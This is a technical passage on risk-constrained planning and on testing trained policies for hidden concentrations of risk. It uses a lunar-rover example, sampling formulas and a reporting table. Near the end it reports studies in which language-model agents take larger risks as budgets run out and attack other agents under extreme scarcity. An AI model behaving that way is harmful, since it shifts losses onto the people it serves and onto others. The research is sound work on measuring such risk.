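- If it gambles, the worst half consists of the quarter of runs that get 0 and another quarter that get 12, and the CVaR is 6.

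The algorithm returns 7.8, which no policy can achieve. It gives state 1 a weight of 1.2 and hence a share of 0.6, at which both options are worth 5, and calculates 0.5 × 1.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 12. A higher weight on state 1 would lower the total for a policy that takes the certain 5, but the algorithm assumes that the agent would then switch to the gamble, whose average is much higher over a larger share.

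Godbout and Durand prove that the algorithm can overestimate the CVaR of a policy's reward but never underestimate it. An overestimate is dangerous for anyone who relies on the figure as a guarantee, because it makes the policy look safer than it is. The calculation is exact for policies that choose their action from the state alone.

Godbout and Durand also show that one policy can't always serve every level of risk, although the prospect of a single policy for all of them was a main attraction of the method. In the same counterexample, planners who start with shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach state 1 with a share of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk. Their analysis covers only deterministic policies.

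### Limits that hold on every path

The strictest approach requires every possible run to meet the limit, not just the average over runs. Haviv prefers a constraint of this type, which caps the share of bad states in each run. Chow and Pavone cite Haviv, and Ross and Varadarajan, for the result that such constraints make planning time-consistent. If every possible run from the start meets the limit, so does every run that continues from a given history, because those runs are among the ones already checked. A run in clear weather that stays well under the limit doesn't allow a run in the storm to exceed it.

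A limit on every path is useless when failure is all or nothing. If losing the rover has a cost of 1, a limit of 1 or more permits every policy, while any limit below 1 requires a failure probability of zero and rules out even the careful route, which fails 1% of the time. Haviv's own example also has no acceptable policy.

Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, suggests that such problems have received less attention because they often have no solution. He argues that they suit resource allocation, where the amount each action uses is known in advance. He adds the amount used so far to the state and assigns an infinite cost to any plan that exceeds the limit, after which ordinary dynamic programming works. The remaining allowance is the limit minus the amount used, so it depends only on what the run has used, unlike the 41% residual budget.

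His example is a server that handles one customer at a time and turns away anyone who arrives while it is busy, at a penalty. The server can pay extra to work faster, but its total extra spending must stay within a fixed sum in every run. The optimal rule is to pay for faster service whenever a customer is being served and enough money remains. If the sum covers three payments, the server pays in the first three periods in which it is busy. Saving a payment for later gains nothing, since faster service is equally likely to free the server whenever it is used.

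When an action's consumption is uncertain, the planner has to reserve enough for the worst case. Suppose a rover has 10 units of energy left, and a drive takes 3 units, or 12 if the wheels slip. The limit forbids the drive even if the chance of slipping is one in a million. If consumption has no upper bound, as with normally distributed noise, the limit forbids every such action.

If a battery can recharge, a limit on total consumption at the end of a run can be met even though the battery ran out partway through. A rover that starts with 100 units, uses 120 and later gains 50 from the sun has a net consumption of 70, which is within its budget, but its battery was empty before it recharged. An anytime constraint instead requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step of every run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by McMahan and Zhu, proves that computing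 any non-trivial, approximately optimal policy under such a constraint is NP-hard.

The problem is difficult because the state has to include the running total. If each of 30 steps can use one of two amounts, there may be about a billion different totals. McMahan and Zhu therefore keep an approximate total on a coarser scale that never exceeds the true one. The calculation takes polynomial time if the largest single cost is not too large. Their policies earn at least as much as the best policy that never exceeds the budget, but they may exceed it by up to a chosen margin. For example, a planner that rounds each step's consumption down to a multiple of 0.1 undercounts the total by at most 5 units over 50 steps. If the battery holds 100 units, the operators can plan with a budget of 95 and be sure that it never runs out.

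A limit that must hold on every path therefore suits energy, money and wear when the operators know the most each action can use and the system can stop before the allowance runs out. A rover that can park in the sun meets these conditions. But repeated faults can strand the lunar rover of Lamarre and colleagues in shadow, so its planners limit the probability of failure instead.

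## Testing a policy for hidden concentrations of risk

Operators may receive a finished policy from a planner or a learning algorithm with no explanation of where it takes its risks. The usual test is to run the policy many times and count the failures. If the rover takes the fast route only in storms, 1,000 runs produce about 49 failures, so the policy meets its 5% limit. But about 40 of those failures come from the roughly 100 runs with a storm.

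The count is also weak evidence about the total failure probability. Statistical model checking, described in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), treats each run as a yes-or-no sample and gives the result a confidence interval. For 49 failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% interval is about 3.7% to 6.4%, so the test does not show that the total is below 5%. Showing that would take about 126,000 runs because the true total is so close to the limit.

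### Choosing the branches

A tester should group runs by what the policy could observe when it made its decision. Suppose half of all storms pass within an hour and carry a 20% risk on the fast route, while the other half last all day and carry a 60% risk. If the rover can't tell them apart when it chooses its route, its execution risk on the fast route is 40% in every storm. A tester who sorted finished runs by the length of the storm would report a 60% branch that no policy could have recognised. Sorting by whether the wheels got stuck would be worse, since almost any policy looks reckless in the runs that failed. If the rover receives a forecast of the storm's length before it chooses, the two kinds of storm are separate branches, and its execution risk on the fast route is 60% in the long storms.

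Groups can also be too broad. If the tester groups all windy runs together and only half of them are storms, the group's risk is 20.5%. A group's average risk never exceeds the risk of its worst member, so the highest true risk among the tester's groups is at most the highest risk in the run and may understate it. Good places to divide the runs are events after which the policy changes its action and events that make the same action more dangerous. If the policy has a memory, two runs in the same state may need separate groups.

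### How many runs each branch needs

With n runs and a failure probability p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 storm runs with a 40% failure probability, this is 4.9 percentage points, so the estimate is precise enough to show that the risk is far above 5%.

Showing that a branch is safe takes more care. If n runs contain no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/n, so 59 storm runs without a loss would show a risk below 5%. But a careful route with a true risk of 1% would fail this test about 45% of the time. If the tester instead uses 93 runs and allows up to one loss, the confidence is the same and the careful route passes 76% of the time.

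These numbers are visits to the branch, not runs of the whole mission. If a branch occurs once in 1,000 runs, getting 100 visits takes about 100,000 runs.

### Restarting from saved states

In a simulator, the tester can save the complete state when a run enters a rare branch and start many new runs from there. Placing the rover directly in a storm would be simpler, but the tester would have to guess its position and battery charge, which depend on what the policy did before. The saved state has to include the policy's memory, and each new run needs fresh random numbers, or all the runs will continue the same way.

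If few runs enter the branch, the tester can approach it in stages. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), the simulator stores a checkpoint whenever a run passes a set level on the way to the rare event, and the next stage starts from these checkpoints. The probability of the event is the product of the probabilities of passing the level at each stage.

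Suppose a one-in-1,000 storm develops through three levels of dust, and a run at one level has a 10% chance of reaching the next. With 1,000 partial runs at each stage, the tester can estimate the storm's probability with a relative error of about 16%, as long as the saved states at each level are similar. Ordinary simulation would need about 37,000 complete runs for the same precision. According to *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and others suggests keeping the number of runs stable across levels, which here requires about ten copies of each run that passes a level.

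Restarting many times from one saved storm measures only that storm's risk. Suppose half of the saved storms have a 20% risk and half have a 60% risk. A thousand restarts from 5 saved storms estimate the average risk with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Spreading the same restarts over 100 saved storms reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points.

### Measuring how much of the risk is avoidable

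The tester can estimate how much of a branch's risk comes from the policy's own choices by training a second policy only to avoid failure and running it from the same saved states. The difference between the two failure rates estimates the avoidable risk. If the second policy loses 3 rovers out of 100 in the storm, the difference is 37 points, with a standard error of about 5, compared with the true value of 39 points calculated earlier. Apart from sampling error, this method can only understate the avoidable risk, because an imperfectly trained second policy fails more often than necessary.

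If a rover has broken down in the shadow, both policies would lose it about 30% of the time, which suggests that the risk is unavoidable. The same result could mean that the second policy never learned to handle breakdowns, so its training should start from saved states in the rare branches as well as from the base.

When the model is small enough, a computer can calculate these probabilities exactly. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained an agent to maintain three bridges over 20 years from a shared budget. The COOL-MC tool builds only the states that the trained policy can reach, and a model checker then computes the probability of a safety violation. This probability was 3.5%, and the theoretical minimum was 0%, so all of the risk was avoidable. Gross warns that the model's probabilities are artificial. The tool can also replace one action with another wherever the policy chooses it and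 recompute the result, which helps find the decisions responsible for the risk. The 3.5% is the total risk from the start of the run, but the same calculation could begin at any reachable state.

### Correcting for the search

A tester who searches many branches for the worst one will find some that look bad by chance. If 200 branches all have a true risk of 5% and each gets 100 runs, the worst will typically show about 12 failures. The simplest remedy is to pick the suspicious branch with one set of runs and measure its risk with a new set.

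New runs in one branch don't show that every other branch is safe. A claim such as "no listed branch has a risk above 10%" needs confidence limits that hold for all the branches at once. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give a sample size for checking m constraints together:

runs per constraint = 2 ln(2m/ζ) / ρ²,

where ζ is the accepted probability of any error and ρ/2 is the margin added to each estimate. A tester can put branches in the place of constraints. With a margin of 2 points and ζ = 5%, one branch needs about 4,600 runs, and 200 branches need about 11,200 each. The number of runs per branch grows slowly with the number of branches because m appears only inside the logarithm.

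### Learning to predict the remaining risk

A list of branches covers only the events that someone thought of. To find others, the tester can train a function that takes any history and predicts the probability of failing from then on. The tester can label every history in the test runs with 1 if its run later failed and 0 if not, and fit the function to these labels. Alternatively, the tester can train the function until its predictions satisfy the recursion for execution risk from one step to the next, which also lets the tester use runs that stopped early.

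Lu and Yi use such a recursion to guarantee that the total discounted cost of a run stays within a budget with a given probability. They build a table that gives, for each state, remaining budget and time, the probability that the budget will run out. They round each cost up and the starting budget down, so that rounding can't hide a violation. If losing the rover always exhausts the budget, each entry in the table is an execution risk.

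The transition probabilities are unknown, so the learner samples the next state n times for each state and action. At each step of the recursion, it uses the probability distribution that gives the highest risk among those close enough to the observed frequencies. For the rover, with four combinations of weather and route, 95% confidence and 40 losses in 100 trials, Lu and Yi's formula gives an upper limit of about 61% on the probability of losing the rover on the fast route in a storm. With 4,000 losses in 10,000 trials, the limit falls to about 42.6%.

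They prove that, at the chosen confidence level, every entry in the table is at least as high as the true risk for all policies in the class at once. This includes a policy selected after seeing the data, because the confidence sets describe the environment and don't depend on the policy. A tester therefore needs no further correction for the number of branches examined. However, the method accepts a policy if the average entry over the starting states is within the limit. A rover policy with a 40% entry for the storm could pass, so the tester has to read the other entries too.

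The guarantee requires a finite set of states, a known limit on how many states can follow any action, and a simulator that can produce samples from any state and action. It covers only deterministic policies. Discounting can also remove late failures from the count. In one of the test problems, the discount factor is 0.95, a visit to the bad state adds 1 to the total before discounting, and the budget is 0.5. A first visit after step 13 is discounted to less than 0.5, so it doesn't count as a violation.

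That problem has eight decision points, each with a safe and a risky action, and allows violations in 13% of runs. With 1,000 samples per state and action, the method returned no policy in any of 150 trials. With 2,000 samples it returned a policy in 30 trials, and with 5,000 or more it always did. A second problem, a battery on a simulated power network, limited the probability of too much overload to 15%. The method returned no policy with 1,000 samples or fewer, and with 5,000 samples it selected the best available policy in all 60 trials. All 599 policies it returned for the battery met the limit under the true model.

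Lu and Yi also trained a randomised policy directly from 168 million simulated runs, then checked it with 602,267 new ones. The violation rate in the check was 12.62%. With the margin of 0.175 percentage points added, this was still below the 13% limit, so they accepted the policy. Its true violation rate was 12.60%.

### Errors in rare states

A neural network trained on ordinary runs has no such guarantee, and its errors are likely to be largest in the branches that matter most. Suppose a one-in-1,000 branch has a 40% risk of failure and every other branch has a 1% risk. A network that predicts about 1% everywhere is 39 percentage points too low in the rare branch, but its mean squared error is only about 1.5% higher than a perfect predictor's. Its average prediction also matches the overall failure rate, so the usual checks would show almost no sign of the error.

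The recursion carries such an error back to earlier states in proportion to the probability of reaching the rare branch from each state. The error is only 0.04 points at the start of the run but about 19.5 points in a state that leads to the branch half the time. A predictor can therefore estimate the total risk well and still be badly wrong just before a dangerous decision.

Testers can still use the predictor to choose which states to test. They can save states where it predicts a high risk, restart runs from them, and report the failure rate of the new runs instead of the prediction. They should also restart from some states where the prediction is low, especially rare ones, since the network may underestimate the risk there. A fixed policy's true failure probability doesn't change on average as a run proceeds, so testers can also check whether the predictions tend to rise or fall in some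 part of the run. If they do, some of the predictions are wrong.

### Whether agents take more risk when resources run low

Rare branches include the late stages of runs in which time, energy or money is nearly gone. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose rewards and losses change a budget and whose run ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent cannot lose more than its remaining budget. They prove that such an agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward when its budget is large. When its budget is small, it tends to play safe to survive if much time remains, but it can become willing to take large risks near the end.

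In one example, an assistant can give a moderate or an extreme answer. The moderate one earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. The extreme one earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With a budget of 10 and one answer left, the assistant can lose at most 10 either way, so the averages become 8 and 9 and it gives the extreme answer. The person it works for may still lose the full 100. Penalising that outcome more heavily doesn't help, because the budget also limits the penalty.

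These results are about optimal agents, but some experiments with trained agents point the same way. In *R2L* (2025), a policy learned to maximise its chance of arriving within a time limit. From one point in the network, it took a shorter but potentially riskier route when fewer than about 17 units of time remained, and sometimes chose longer or safer paths when it had more. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead varied the safety budget that an agent received beforehand. In one setting, agents with a budget of 0.1 crashed 124 times on average during training, compared with 0.3 times for a budget of 0.001. This experiment shows how agents respond to the size of the budget, but not how one agent behaves as its budget runs down.

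For language models, the evidence is mixed. Jarne Ornia and colleagues offered five models a choice between a coin that always pays $1 and one that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Each model started with $1 and would stop playing if it ran out. With three rounds to play, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose the gamble, which is the better choice under these rules. With ten rounds, or when told to answer quickly, these three models took the safe coin. The two models without extended reasoning always took the safe coin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as an illustration and do not claim statistical significance.

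In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six newer models play poker and cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100. They ran ten sessions of 100 hands for each condition. Most models entered fewer hands when they had fewer chips. GPT-5.4 kept entering them but raised less often at 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. These results don't contradict the coin experiment, because the models weren't given the number of hands left and so couldn't respond to an approaching end. Having fewer chips also changes which poker strategy is best, and Rong and colleagues did not measure how often a model went broke.

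In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), larger models attacked other agents in over 80% of cases when resources were extremely scarce. The attack rate measures aggression, which doesn't necessarily raise the agent's own chance of failure.

None of these experiments tracked how a trained agent's execution risk changed as its remaining failure budget shrank. A tester who suspects such a change should group the runs by the resources and time remaining, save states where both are low, and start new runs from them. For the rover, this means testing a low battery near the end of the mission separately from a low battery at the start.

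### What the report should contain

For the rover, a test with 1,000 ordinary runs and 100 runs of the safety-trained policy in storms would give the following figures.

| Figure | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total failure probability | 4.9% | 0.7 points |
| Highest avoidable risk found (storm, before choosing a route) | 37 points | 5 points |
| Probability of entering a branch with an execution risk above 20% | 10% | 0.9 points |

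A report of the highest avoidable risk should include the history where it occurs, the number of branches the tester examined and the failure rates of both policies. The tester would need fresh storm runs to estimate the figure in the table if they had found the storm by searching through many branches.

The probability of entering a dangerous branch shows how often the operators should expect to face one. By the martingale argument, the 5% bound guarantees only that this probability is at most 25%. The probability also includes unavoidable danger, such as breakdowns in the shadow. Before the test, the operators should choose the level of failure risk at which a branch counts as dangerous, because the result depends on it. With a level of 45% instead of 20%, the same rover policy would have a reported probability of zero.
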